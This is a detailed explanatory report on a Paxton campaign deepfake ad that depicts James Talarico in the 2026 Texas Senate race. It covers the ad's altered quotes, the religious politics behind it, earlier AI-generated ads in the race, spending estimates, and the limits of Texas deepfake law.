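Several of the real statements would have worked as an attack without AI. Paxton's campaign could have played recordings of Talarico saying that God is nonbinary and that he was a Christian who hated Christianity. Voters were entitled to hear those remarks because Talarico made them and was running for high office. The ad's defenders and critics came to disagree mainly about whether the authenticity of these statements made the whole ad fair.

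**Altered wording** affects fewer lines but harms accuracy more. Changing "God is" to "God was" is harmless, and adding "Look" doesn't change the literal meaning. Replacing "sexes" with "genders" and adding "radical" to "feminist" matter more, because Talarico could truthfully deny saying the altered lines on the occasions when he came closest to them. The line about worship may also be altered, or it may have no original at all.

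Campaigns were misrepresenting speakers by leaving out context before AI, and they can do it with genuine footage. A Paxton ad checked by the Dallas Observer used a real clip in which Talarico applied the word "radical" to himself. In the full quotation, he was predicting what Republicans would call him: "They're going to call me a radical leftist." In "King James," the missing context matters most for the line about hating Christianity, which Talarico followed immediately with his reasons for staying, and for the line about six sexes, which was about intersex children.

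The invented recital is the part of the ad that no recording could have supplied. Talarico had preached sermons, quoted the Bible in the legislature and argued for unusual interpretations of it, but he treated the text itself as authoritative. The ad shows him replacing that text with his own, which for a Christian viewer is a much graver offense than reading Genesis badly. The ad's evidence that he did this is a performance that Paxton's campaign generated. Changing "genders" to "sexes" and deleting "radical" would have brought the words closer to the record, but the scene would still have shown him rewriting scripture.

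## Why did the ad attack Talarico's religion?

Talarico had built much of his political career on his religion. When he entered the Senate race in September 2025, he had 1.2 million followers on TikTok, while the Texas Democratic Party had 73,000. The Texas Tribune's *James Talarico’s progressive take on Christianity made him an online sensation* (2025) credited much of that following to videos in which he preached or argued with Republican colleagues about religion in public schools. Paxton's campaign distorted what had made him famous by having an AI-generated Talarico recite scripture.

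### What Talarico preached

Talarico grew up attending St. Andrew's Presbyterian in Austin. His denomination put the church's pastor, Jim Rigby, on trial in the 1990s for ordaining gay and lesbian clergy, and Rigby was still Talarico's pastor in 2026. Talarico earned a master's degree in theological studies in 2025 and was on leave from further training for the ministry during the campaign. He had hesitated between running for the Senate and continuing his studies until Rigby told him that a campaign could be "a form of ministry," according to *How Christianity became a battleground in the Texas Senate race* (Radcliffe, 2026).

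Talarico based his message on two commandments from the Gospels, to love God and to love one's neighbor. He said he learned their importance from his grandfather, a Baptist preacher in South Texas. He drew most of his politics from the second, including health care for everyone, well-funded public schools and a welcome for immigrants. He also relied on Matthew 25, where Jesus says that God will judge people by whether they fed the hungry and took in the stranger. Many evangelicals apply that passage mainly to the end times, as The Texas Observer's *‘Fake’ Christian?* points out, but Talarico read it as a guide to present-day policy.

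Talarico made his most disputed argument, about abortion, on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2025. In the Gospel of Luke, an angel tells Mary that she will bear Jesus, and she answers that God's will should be done. Talarico said the angel had asked Mary whether she wanted this. He concluded that "creation has to be done with consent" and that nobody could force a woman to create. In other interviews, he said he supported abortion rights because of his faith and that the Bible did not address the subject.

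Religion Unplugged's *As Talarico Eyes Senate Bid, Religion Becomes A Texas Battleground* lists several verses that conservatives cited in reply. In Psalm 139 God forms a person in the womb, in Jeremiah 1 God knows the prophet before birth, and in Luke the unborn John the Baptist leaps inside his mother. None of these verses mentions abortion, but they suggest that God cares about life before birth. Talarico's reading of Luke is the weaker part of his case, because the angel announces the pregnancy without asking Mary anything, and her agreement to conceive a child is poor evidence about ending a pregnancy.

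He defended LGBTQ+ people by arguing that everyone is made in God's image and that the command to love one's neighbor has no exception for gender or sexual orientation. He told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that the religious right had taught Christians to care most about abortion and gay marriage, "two issues that Jesus never talked about." He acknowledged that "people of good faith" could reach other conclusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate hopeful Talarico touts his faith* noted that he called Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV spiritual heroes although both opposed abortion.

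### The churchgoers Democrats hoped to win

Texas has become less Christian, but Christians are still a large majority. They made up 84% of adults in 2007 and 67% in the Pew Research Center's latest large survey, Axios (2025) reported. Religion Unplugged gives Pew's breakdown:

| Religious group | Share of Texas adults |
|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestant | 27% |
| Catholic | 22% |
| Mainline Protestant | 10% |
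| Historically Black Protestant | 5% |
| Other | 10% |
| No religious affiliation | 26% |

Talarico was a mainline Protestant. The mainline denominations are older and generally more liberal, and include Methodists, Episcopalians and his own Presbyterian Church (USA). Evangelicals put more emphasis on salvation through Jesus alone and on the literal truth of the Bible, and white evangelicals are among the Republican Party's most loyal voters. They made up around a quarter of the Texas electorate, and almost 90% of them voted for Trump in 2024. A breakdown in Baptist News Global put them at only 14% of the Texas population, behind Hispanic Catholics at 19%. White evangelicals' larger share of the electorate probably comes from their higher turnout and from differences in how pollsters define the group.

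Democrats could therefore hope to compete for the many Christians who were not white evangelicals and to reduce their heavy losses among white evangelicals. Christian Menefee, a Democratic congressman who supported Talarico, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some Christians had voted Republican because they had never heard Democrats talk openly about faith. The Washington Examiner's *Can the Democrats get religion?* reported that the party hoped Talarico would attract Christians who had tired of Trump, "especially with Paxton as a foil."

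Many Democratic voters were not religious. Researchers at the University of Texas' Texas Politics Project suggested before the primary that secular Democrats might support Talarico because his faith could help the party win statewide, whether or not they shared it. DeRose (2026), in *Faith is a centerpiece of Texas Senate candidate James Talarico's campaign*, found a Houston voter who reasoned this way. Another said she would be "turned off" by religious talk about policy. Talarico adjusted to his audience. On one Sunday, he preached on the Gospel of Luke at a Black Baptist church and then told a Democratic town hall that theocracy was the most dangerous form of government.

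Some doubted that conservative churchgoers would vote for Talarico. Matt Shaheen, a Republican state representative and Baptist deacon, called the idea "naive" and said that Talarico's use of the Bible probably frustrated evangelicals. The Week's *Is James Talarico's Texas win a sign of a rising religious left?* quotes Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, as saying that many conservative Christians in Texas would "rather dance with the Devil" than with a Democrat who went to church.

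Fox News surveyed 1,006 registered voters in late July and found Talarico ahead of Paxton by 51% to 48%, according to Texas Politics Project's *Texas 2026 U.S. Senate Poll Tracker* (2026). The Texas Tribune reported that Paxton had the support of 78% of white evangelicals and 57% of people who regularly attended worship.

If white evangelicals cast a quarter of the vote, a fall from 90% to 78% would lower the Republican's statewide share by about three points, which is more than O'Rourke's losing margin in 2018. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the Fox sample is only about 250 people, so the 78% could easily be off by five points. Some of the defectors may have been rejecting Paxton more than choosing Talarico. In the same poll, 36% of Republicans worried that Paxton lacked the character to serve, according to the write-up quoted in Off the Kuff's *Fox News poll*.

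### Paxton's appeal to conservative Christians

Paxton also ran as a man of faith, citing his record of defending conservative Christians in court. At a July rally in McAllen, he recalled one of his first cases as attorney general. A school had made a teacher take down a Christmas display in which the cartoon character Linus quotes the Bible, and Paxton's office took her side. He later supported a football coach who lost his job after praying at games, and a baker who refused on religious grounds to make a gender-transition cake. He also opposed abortion and gay marriage.

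Paxton wanted more Christianity in public schools. "We want the Word of God opened, the Ten Commandments displayed," he wrote on his office's website, and he defended in court a Texas law that puts the commandments in classrooms. In May 2023, Talarico had called an earlier bill on the same subject "idolatrous" and "exclusionary," in a clip that drew more than 5.7 million views on X. Paxton had the more popular position, at least on school prayer. Religion News Service (2025), citing Pew data, reported that Texas was one of 14 states where 60% of people approved of teachers leading Christian prayers.

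Paxton questioned a strict separation of church and state and argued that the phrase does not appear in the Constitution. He is right that the phrase is absent; it became famous through an 1802 letter by Thomas Jefferson. But the First Amendment forbids Congress to establish a religion, and the Supreme Court has applied the same rule to the states since 1947. Tisa Wenger, a historian of religion at Yale, told The Texas Tribune that older American traditions had treated separation as the basis of religious freedom, but that a more conservative approach had gained ground in the past two decades.

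Paxton's personal life made this appeal harder. In July 2025 his wife Angela, a state senator, filed for divorce "on biblical grounds" and accused him of adultery, which he denied. Many evangelicals disapprove of divorce but accept it after adultery, because Jesus appears to make that exception in the Gospel of Matthew. To churchgoers, her phrase meant that she was leaving for a reason the Bible allowed. Cornyn quoted the phrase in a television ad before the March primary, whose narrator said that "Crooked Ken Paxton cheated on his wife." Paxton's campaign responded with an ad in which his daughter said that he loved God and his family, The Texas Tribune reported. The couple had reached a settlement by July 2026.

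Talarico's side raised the subject less directly. When his campaign launched a coalition of religious supporters in October, the actor Jordan Walker Ross, who appears in a television series about Jesus, said many politicians talked about Christian values without showing them in "the way that they live."

Paxton's church attendance was also in question. Baptist News Global reported that he was still on the membership rolls of Prestonwood Baptist, a large church north of Dallas, but had not attended for about eight years. His campaign told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was worshipping at churches across the state.

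Paxton presented his troubles as evidence of God's favor. He told a conference of religious conservatives in June that God had "delivered" him from impeachment, and he compared himself with Peter, Paul and David, biblical figures who were "not particularly perfect." A supporter at a Houston rally said people complained that Paxton had cheated on his wife, but King David had too, and they should "get over it."

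### From "God is nonbinary" to the stump speech

A few Republicans questioned Talarico's Christianity as soon as he entered the race. State Representative Jeff Leach said in September 2025 that Talarico "isn't reading the same Bible I'm reading." The organized attack began in March 2026, within days of his primary victory. Republicans, including Governor Greg Abbott, members of Congress and the NRSC (the campaign arm of Senate Republicans), spread Talarico's "God is nonbinary" comment and other old remarks across social media.

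At this stage religion was one subject among several, and The Texas Tribune found Republicans also circulating Talarico's posts about race, policing and immigration. But some critics already questioned whether he was a Christian at all. Representative Brandon Gill quoted the biblical warning against "false prophets," and Josh Howerton, the pastor of a Dallas megachurch, said progressives like Talarico would hollow out a religion and "wear it like a skin suit." As Abbott attacked Talarico at a campaign event, someone in the audience shouted that Talarico was the Antichrist.

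In June, Republicans went beyond Talarico's remarks and also attacked the people and institutions that had influenced him. The NRSC posted a Daily Wire article by Le Mahieu (2026) about St. Andrew's and Rigby, and later a New York Post article about the theologian who had hosted him on a podcast in 2021. The Republican National Committee circulated audio from that podcast, in which he called himself a Christian who hated Christianity. At the state party's convention, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick accused Talarico of blasphemy and predicted that he would go to hell if he kept campaigning "against God." Talarico replied, "Love feels like blasphemy when you worship power," The Texas Tribune reported.

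Paxton now made the argument himself. In June he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that Talarico did not understand Christianity "in any form or fashion," according to The Washington Times (2026). In McAllen the next month, he began to list his differences with Talarico, named family, and then corrected himself, saying, "Actually, let me talk about faith first." He spent the next minute on Talarico's religion. By August these criticisms were a regular part of his stump speech, so "King James" presented in a new form what he had already been telling crowds.

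### Exposing his beliefs or discrediting his appeal

Paxton explained his reason on Patrick's podcast on June 25, saying it was "deceptive" for Talarico to present ideas from liberal theology as historical Christianity. He called those ideas "literally the opposite of Christianity." At a rally in July, he described Talarico as a "deceiver" who was hiding who he really was. By this account, the attack warned Christian voters about beliefs they would reject if they knew of them. *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus* (Giatti, 2026) described the ad as accusing Talarico of weaponizing Christianity for political purposes, although nobody in the ad makes that accusation.

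Many Texas Christians objected to Talarico's beliefs. An evangelical voter from Dallas told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Talarico's reading of the Bible was "blasphemous" and that God would judge him. The religious journal First Things argued that he had replaced Christian doctrine with Democratic priorities. In Texas, his denomination has about 81,000 members, while the Southern Baptist Convention has 3.3 million.

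But his views were ordinary within that denomination. Bee Moorhead, a church elder who had taught him at seminary, told The Texas Observer that his politics and use of the Bible were "extremely consistent" with the denomination's teachings. Duane Bidwell, a Presbyterian pastor in California, said that such ideas had been mainstream among Presbyterians for 30 or 40 years. Josh Robinson, a pastor in Austin, placed Talarico inside the church's "big tent," at its progressive end. Robinson acknowledged that more conservative members would object to calling God nonbinary.

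Whether most Texas Christians reject Talarico's beliefs depends on the belief. It is plausible that most reject the word "nonbinary" and his argument about Mary and abortion, but much less plausible that most reject the idea that God has no sex, which the Catholic Catechism also teaches. A group's size also doesn't show whether it is faithful to the Bible. Elesha Coffman, a historian at Baylor University, traced American arguments over "correct" Christianity to the Civil War, when defenders of slavery cited particular verses and abolitionists appealed to a broader understanding of God and human nature.

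Democrats gave a different explanation. Matt Angle, a Democratic strategist, said in March that Republicans needed a culture war to keep the election from being about insurance premiums, utility bills and wages. He called Talarico "a particular problem for them" because Talarico spoke about his faith with passion and authenticity. Talarico said that Paxton was using old clips to distract from corruption. A columnist for FāVS News, a religion site, thought Talarico's critics cared little about the nature of God and were really attacking his support for transgender people and other marginalized people. These are inferences by people who opposed Paxton or sympathized with Talarico, and none had inside knowledge of Paxton's campaign.

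Better evidence for this explanation comes from Republicans. The NRSC posted Le Mahieu's article, which argued that the positions of Talarico's church put him at odds with the voters the media thought were open to his "religious pitch." Patrick complained that it was Talarico "who decided to bring the Bible into this election." Both were responding to Talarico's appeal to Christians as well as to his theology.

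The two explanations are compatible, since showing churchgoers that a candidate holds beliefs they reject also discredits his appeal to them. But the choice of lines in "King James" fits the second explanation somewhat better. Most of the lines are about God, Jesus and Christianity, and they make Talarico sound as if he only pretends to be a Christian. The script never mentions abortion, the issue on which he disagreed most plainly with both Catholic teaching and most evangelicals. An ad meant mainly to inform Christians about his positions would probably have included it. However, Paxton's campaign may also have left it out because the subject could alienate moderates, or because the stranger remarks made a better parody.

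Attacking Talarico's doctrine may also have helped Paxton by shifting the contest from personal conduct to religious belief. In the Fox poll, 59% of voters were concerned about Paxton's character, while 47% were concerned that Talarico was too extreme. Evangelical supporters told The Philadelphia Inquirer that everyone sins and needs forgiveness, but they were far less willing to excuse false teaching. The attack could also bring back reluctant Republicans, whom he needed because a quarter of Republicans who did not identify with Trump's MAGA movement were supporting Talarico. Paxton's campaign never described such a strategy in public.

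The attack might have worked on voters like Roche Coleman, a pastor near Houston. He told Radcliffe in October that he would "reluctantly" vote for Paxton. He called Paxton's policies average at best and found his private life unflattering, but abortion, transgender rights and the autonomy of churches mattered more to him. He also thought Talarico's denomination and pastors were outside orthodox Christianity.

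## How had AI been used in the race's earlier ads?

Paxton's campaign had used AI in its advertising before "King James," and earlier ads had also featured a fake Talarico. Candidates in both parties' primaries experimented with AI over the winter, and a lifelike imitation of Talarico appeared in March, the week after he won his nomination. By Labor Day, the NRSC, two outside groups and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had released ads with AI-generated versions of him. Paxton's campaign later reused lines from some of those ads.

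### Experiments in the primaries

In mid-January, Paxton posted a video of an AI-generated Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, then Talarico's primary opponent. Paxton's post explained that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" and she had called him her "best partner" in the Senate. According to the Texas Tribune, the video clearly looked like animation, because the dancers moved unnaturally and people in the background had no faces. Small text at the end described "certain video" in the ad as AI satire, according to Dale's CNN article *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. Viewers who stopped watching early would have missed the label, but they would probably still have recognized the video as fake.

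Cornyn's campaign soon released a more polished fake with no label. It showed Cornyn's rival Wesley Hunt holding a Pomeranian, to mock him as a "show dog." The Texas Tribune cited AI-detection tools that put the probability that AI was used at 99%, though it warned that such tools make mistakes. It also pointed to blurred signs and an oddly folded American flag as evidence.

Cornyn had also posted AI images of Democrats as Hollywood monsters. One, which viewers were unlikely to mistake for a photograph, showed Talarico as "Taxula," a fanged vampire in a suit, clutching a tax bill.

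Crockett seems to have used AI to make herself look good. Her February ad ended with an image of her in a huge crowd of supporters. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the image as made with Google's AI. Her campaign praised the "real craft" behind the ad but would not say whether it had used AI.

Candidates in much smaller races had already used the technique, so any Senate campaign could afford it. Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, released a parody in which a deepfake of her opponent, Representative Angelia Orr, speaks in a cloned voice and appears alongside fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The clothes and setting closely resembled those in a real interview Orr had given four years earlier. A narrator disclosed the use of AI at the very end.

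### The NRSC's "dramatic reading"

The NRSC released the first realistic AI-generated version of Talarico on March 11. The fake Talarico beams in front of a Texas flag and reads the real candidate's old social media posts aloud, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. He talks to the camera for more than a minute of the 85-second online ad. The committee had used a deepfake in a similar way in 2025 against Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

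The posts were real. Most dated from 2021 and concerned race, religion and transgender people, and in one from 2013 Talarico recalled attending a Planned Parenthood event as a teenager. But the AI-generated Talarico also comments on the posts, and Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico had ever made those comments. According to a transcript published by the NRSC, the AI version adds "So true, so true" after a post about radicalized white men as a terrorist threat, introduces the post about God being nonbinary as "touching," and says "Should have been a preacher" after a post about learning the values of equality and inclusion as a child.

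Someone familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that the committee had only visualized Talarico's real words, but had no comment on the asides. Those asides change what the posts appear to reveal about him, because the ad shows him rereading all of them with delight. A post from 2021 can show what Talarico thought that year, but not how he felt about it in 2026, when he was already describing some of his old language as provocative.

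The committee also simplified one of the posts. In the ad, Talarico reads the full phrase "radicalized white men," and then a second voice whispers only "white men." The NRSC's press release left out "radicalized" too, accusing him of "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat."

The ad carried an inconspicuous AI label for almost its entire length. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, then became smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the AI-generated Talarico spoke. They returned in slightly larger, darker type for the last five seconds. A narrator also called the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end, which hints at an impersonation without mentioning AI.

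Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed the ad for Dale. He found the face and voice very good and, apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, called the video "hyper-realistic." He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake, and said he had missed the label when he first watched. If a professional can overlook a label, many other viewers probably will too, though one expert's experience doesn't show how the public saw the ad.

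Farid also argued that the ad could be deceptive even if every post was real, because seeing a candidate read the words "lands differently" from seeing them in print. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more positive about the label. She thought it reflected a shift from using synthetic media covertly to disclosing it to viewers. The NRSC's label fits that description only partly, because the type was easy to miss.

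### From "Love Shack" to the operating room

Before the May runoff, Cornyn's campaign used AI against Paxton in a parody of the B-52s' "Love Shack." In the ad, an AI-generated man resembling Paxton rides in a car with two women whose faces are covered by black squares marked "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2." According to Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*, records from Paxton's impeachment trial showed that he had used an Uber account under the name "Dave P." to visit the home of an Austin developer and the apartment of a woman with whom he was allegedly having an affair. The campaign invented the scene and wrote its own lyrics, but they referred to evidence from the trial. The article did not mention an AI label.

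By the time Paxton won the nomination, he had both sponsored AI ads and been the target of them. After the runoff, most of the attention shifted to Talarico. On June 9, Governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico, which Gemini also attributed to Google's AI. The conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity then spent several days releasing six AI-generated ads that mocked Talarico.

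One of these earlier ads is the closest to "King James" in subject. It shows a disheveled Talarico standing in the middle of a street with a sign around his neck that reads "God is nonbinary." He proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" who helped him reckon with his whiteness and masculinity, while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact. The quote on the sign is accurate, but the line about Jesus adds the word "radical," as Paxton's ad does.

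The other ads in the series mixed quotation and invention in different proportions, as Tuquero found:

- **A song.** Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring." He had never endorsed that, and had said in an interview on June 8 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.
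- **A welcome mat.** Talarico rolls out a mat at a border fence as armed men with tattoos cheer. He had really called for a "giant welcome mat" at the border, but in the same sentence he had asked for "a lock on the door."
- **A language lesson.** Two women discuss a new language called "Talarico," a joke about his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus."

Facebook had shown the six ads about 1.4 million times by June 22, probably to fewer people than that, since one person can see an ad more than once. Tuquero did not describe any AI labels on them.

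In August, the American Principles Project, a socially conservative group supporting Paxton, used AI to cast Talarico as a surgeon in an ad. The ad imitates the "daisy" ad from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which a small girl picks the petals off a flower before a nuclear explosion. In the remake, the girl is in a hospital bed with an oxygen mask, and a doctor who turns out to be Talarico tells her to "keep counting." A narrator warns that "the trans industry preys on confused children," according to Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026).

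Talarico's one line is invented, but the ad's more serious fabrication is showing him in charge of the kind of operation he had said in June that he opposed for children. Raw Story did not report whether the ad carried an AI label.

Patrick's ad, which appeared over Labor Day weekend, was much lighter. It shows three Democrats at college football games, and Patrick's opponent, Vikki Goodwin, has the largest part. At a University of Texas game, she proposes taxes on soda, brisket and happiness, and a "nostalgia surcharge." Gina Hinojosa, the candidate for governor, demands a permit for the finger guns that Texas Tech fans make. Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the 12th Man, the school's name for its fans, has to be so gendered. The San Antonio Current called the statements fabricated but did not say how Patrick had labeled them. Few viewers would have believed in a happiness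 tax, but the tofu joke repeated the false claim that Talarico was a vegan.

### What "King James" added

Paxton's campaign released "King James" within days of Patrick's ad. It was far more realistic than Paxton's own January video, in which the dancing Cornyn looked like a cartoon. The Talarico in the September ad was lifelike enough for the press to call him a deepfake. The realism was less of an advance over the NRSC's ad, which Farid had already found hard to distinguish from real footage.

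The bigger change was in what the realistic figure said. The NRSC had its Talarico read genuine posts and invented only short remarks between them. Citizens for Sanity invented more freely, but put its preacher in a scene so absurd that it signaled caricature. Paxton's campaign altered Talarico's statements and fitted them into verses of scripture. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that the AI-generated Talarico also writes in a Bible with a crayon. The crayon is an obvious joke that gives an attentive viewer a reason to doubt the footage, but it also makes the accusation more concrete by showing him defacing the book.

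"King James" also had a different kind of sponsor. Earlier ads with a lifelike Talarico came from a party committee, outside groups and a politician running for another office. This one came from Paxton himself, who took responsibility for it by appearing on screen to approve it. A candidate can disown an outside group's ad by pointing out that he had no part in making it, although the public may not notice the distinction. Raw Story, for example, quoted a Mother Jones writer who described the surgeon ad as the Paxton campaign's attack, even though the American Principles Project had released it.

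### Counting AI ads across the country

Texas was unusual in how often AI ads targeted one candidate, but campaigns elsewhere were making similar ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported that an ad in a Kentucky congressional primary showed a fake Thomas Massie, a Republican, holding hands with two progressive Democrats. In Maryland, a Democrat used AI only for a brief shot of men in suits throwing golden basketballs at a carnival.

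The Wesleyan Media Project's estimate of more than $137 million, published on October 15 in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), covers ads of both kinds. The project explained its method in a September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Researchers counted an ad if it carried an AI label, if AdImpact or the news media reported that it used AI, or if their own staff suspected AI and the team confirmed it. They used AdImpact's estimate of what each ad's sponsor spent to run it on broadcast television, streaming television or digital platforms.

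This method misses ads in which nobody noticed the AI, so the project called its total an undercount. But it also counts the full cost of running an ad even if AI was used for only one shot, such as, in Rogelberg's example, a handshake that replaces stock footage. The $137 million is therefore a minimum for spending on ads containing some AI, not for spending on deepfakes of candidates.

The project's first count came out in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The October count found AI-generated ads in 34 states, and Greenwood (2026) gives further details of it in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

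| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | not given | 48% | Wesleyan Media Project, September release |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| To October 11 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% | Rogelberg, Greenwood |

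Labels became less common as the number of ads grew. The true share of ads with labels was probably lower than 27%, because the researchers looked for AI ads partly by searching for labels, which made unlabeled ones easier to miss.

Republicans were also outspending Democrats on ads overall, but not by nearly enough to explain an 88% share. In Senate races from September 28 to October 11, they accounted for about 58% of the spending on the two parties' candidates. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, attributed the gap to the party's more favorable view of AI. The White House may have encouraged that view. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the White House's AI-generated posts praising Trump and mocking his critics had set the tone for Republican campaigns.

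The total kept rising until the election. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Poynter, a journalism institute (cited in Deck, 2026). Poynter also found that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

"King James" probably accounts for very little of the race's ad spending. Between September 8 and 27, advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas Senate race, but Paxton spent almost nothing beyond about $800,000 in coordination with his party, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Over the next two weeks, his campaign spent about $670,000 of the race's $96 million.

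## Did any law or platform rule apply to the ad?

Texas has had a criminal law against election deepfakes since 2019, but it probably did not cover "King James." The law excludes candidates for federal office, and it applies only in the last 30 days before an election, a period that began almost four weeks after the ad came out. Federal law required Paxton to put his name to a broadcast ad, and he did. If his campaign bought television time for the ad, federal law prevented stations from rejecting it because of its content.

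### The Texas deepfake law

Texas was the first state to ban deepfakes in campaign ads, according to Yu (2026) in the Houston Chronicle's *Why so many Texas campaign ads use AI despite deepfake ban*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* created the ban by adding an offense to section 255.004 of the state's Election Code. The current *Election Code* defines a "deep fake video" as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur. Anyone who makes such a video and has it published or distributed in the last 30 days before an election commits a crime if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, which KEYT reported can mean up to a year in jail.

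Leaving aside the exclusion for federal candidates, the elements fit "King James" unevenly:

| Element | Does it fit the ad? |
|---|---|
| The video appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Yes. Talarico never gave the recital. |
| Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Yes. The narrator calls Talarico "wrong for Texas." |
| Intent to deceive | Open to argument |
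| The same person creates the video and causes its publication | Probably, but a prosecutor would have to identify who did both |
| Publication or distribution within 30 days of the election | Not when the campaign released it; unclear afterwards |

Talarico had said something close to most of the lines, but that would not help the campaign much under the first element. The law is about an action that did not occur, such as reading a mock Bible aloud.

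Intent to deceive would be harder to prove. An AI label is not an automatic defense under the Texas law, but it is evidence of the creator's intent. A campaign that clearly tells viewers it generated the footage is unlikely to be trying to pass it off as real. A small or brief label would be weaker evidence, because a creator who wanted to deceive people might include one that few would notice. Paxton's lawyers could also have pointed to the crayon and "Let there be six genders" as signs of parody. His approval statement would have helped less, since it does not disclose the use of AI.

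The election was on November 3, so the 30-day window opened on October 4. The ad was out by September 8. To bring the ad within the law, a prosecutor would have to show that the campaign was still distributing it in October, for example by paying to show it online. It is unclear whether the campaign did. The Wesleyan Media Project's estimate of Paxton's ad spending around that time covers all his ads together. The ad could also have stayed on the campaign's social media accounts without new spending, but the statute does not make clear whether leaving an old post online counts as causing its publication or distribution within the window.

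The window covers all of early in-person voting, which began on October 19 in 2026, and the days when a candidate has the least time to answer a fake. But it leaves out the months when many voters form their first impression of a candidate. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero in June that much of the damage would already be done by the time the law applied.

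### Why the law did not reach a Senate candidate

Several news organizations reported that the law covers only state races, and the Texas Election Code supports this for Paxton himself. Section 251.006 exempts candidates for federal office from Title 15, which contains the deepfake offense. Paxton was running for the US Senate, a federal office, so the law would not have applied to him even if he had released "King James" the day before the election.

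The exclusion mentions candidates but not super PACs, party committees or consultants who work on federal races, so a prosecutor could argue that the law still applies to them. They could reply that it makes little sense to exclude candidates but not their supporters, and that federal campaign law overrides state law on many aspects of federal elections. The usual summary, that the law covers only state races, therefore slightly oversimplifies the statute.

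Some reporting implied that Texas had no law on AI in political ads. The San Antonio Current wrote that none existed, and The Texas Tribune called the situation in February a "free-for-all." Both descriptions were close to the truth for the Senate race but wrong for Texas as a whole. A candidate for governor who released a deceptive deepfake of an opponent in mid-October, for example, would have risked prosecution.

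A newer Texas law on AI, House Bill 149, did not cover the ad either. It regulates companies that develop or provide AI systems, as well as government agencies. The Austin Chronicle explained that Paxton could not use his state office and its money to generate deepfakes, but that his campaign only used the technology and so faced no penalty. As attorney general, Paxton was also the only official who could enforce the law.

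### Texas lawmakers tried to require labels

Texas legislators tried several times to strengthen the 2019 law. A 2023 Senate bill would have widened the window to 90 days, which would have included the date "King James" appeared. *H.B. No. 401*, which González proposed in 2025, would have removed the time limit. Neither bill became law.

Talarico wrote one of the 2025 bills, *H.B. No. 2795*. It would also have removed the time limit, and it would have created a lesser offense for deceptively altered still images. A clear label would have been a defense for someone who published an altered image. For deepfake videos, a label would have remained only one piece of evidence about intent.

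Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the Texas House, proposed the bill that would have done the most for labeling. *C.S.H.B. No. 366*, by Phelan and Darby, would have required a disclosure in any political ad showing a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct that "did not occur in reality." The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the disclosure's font, size and color, which would have prevented advertisers from complying with small, pale type in a corner. Breaking the rule would have been a crime, but broadcasters, internet companies and billboard owners would not have been liable for other people's ads.

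Phelan compared the disclosure to the "paid for by" line that political ads already carry, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). He had faced many false ads in his own primary. Trump had endorsed his opponent, but Phelan said voters became so unsure of what was real that some refused to believe it. Opponents of the bill said the state could end up jailing people over silly memes. Andy Hopper, a Republican representative, said that government should not act as "a nanny state police force." The House passed the bill 102 to 40, but it stalled in the Senate.

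The Senate had unanimously passed its own bill, *S.B. No. 893* (Johnson and Kolkhorst, 2025), in March 2025. It would have removed the 30-day limit, extended the law to audio recordings and exempted anything that a reasonable viewer would understand as satire. It would also have let the person depicted ask a court to stop further violations. That might have helped a candidate more than a prosecution, which could easily begin after the election. In *SB 893*, Texas Policy Research, a group that judges bills partly by whether they limit government, recommended voting against the bill unless lawmakers clarified the labeling rules and the protection for satire. The bill did not pass the House.

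All these bills would have amended chapter 255, in Title 15 of the Election Code, but none changed the exclusion for federal candidates. Even if Texas had enacted them all, Paxton would still have been free to release "King James" without a label. The bills would have mattered more for Dan Patrick, who was running for state office when he released his football ad. Patrick presides over the Senate, where Phelan's bill stalled.

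### Federal rules on candidates' ads

Congress had not passed a general law on deepfakes in campaign ads when "King James" appeared, and Axios described federal legislation on the subject as essentially nonexistent. Older rules that lawmakers had written for other problems still applied.

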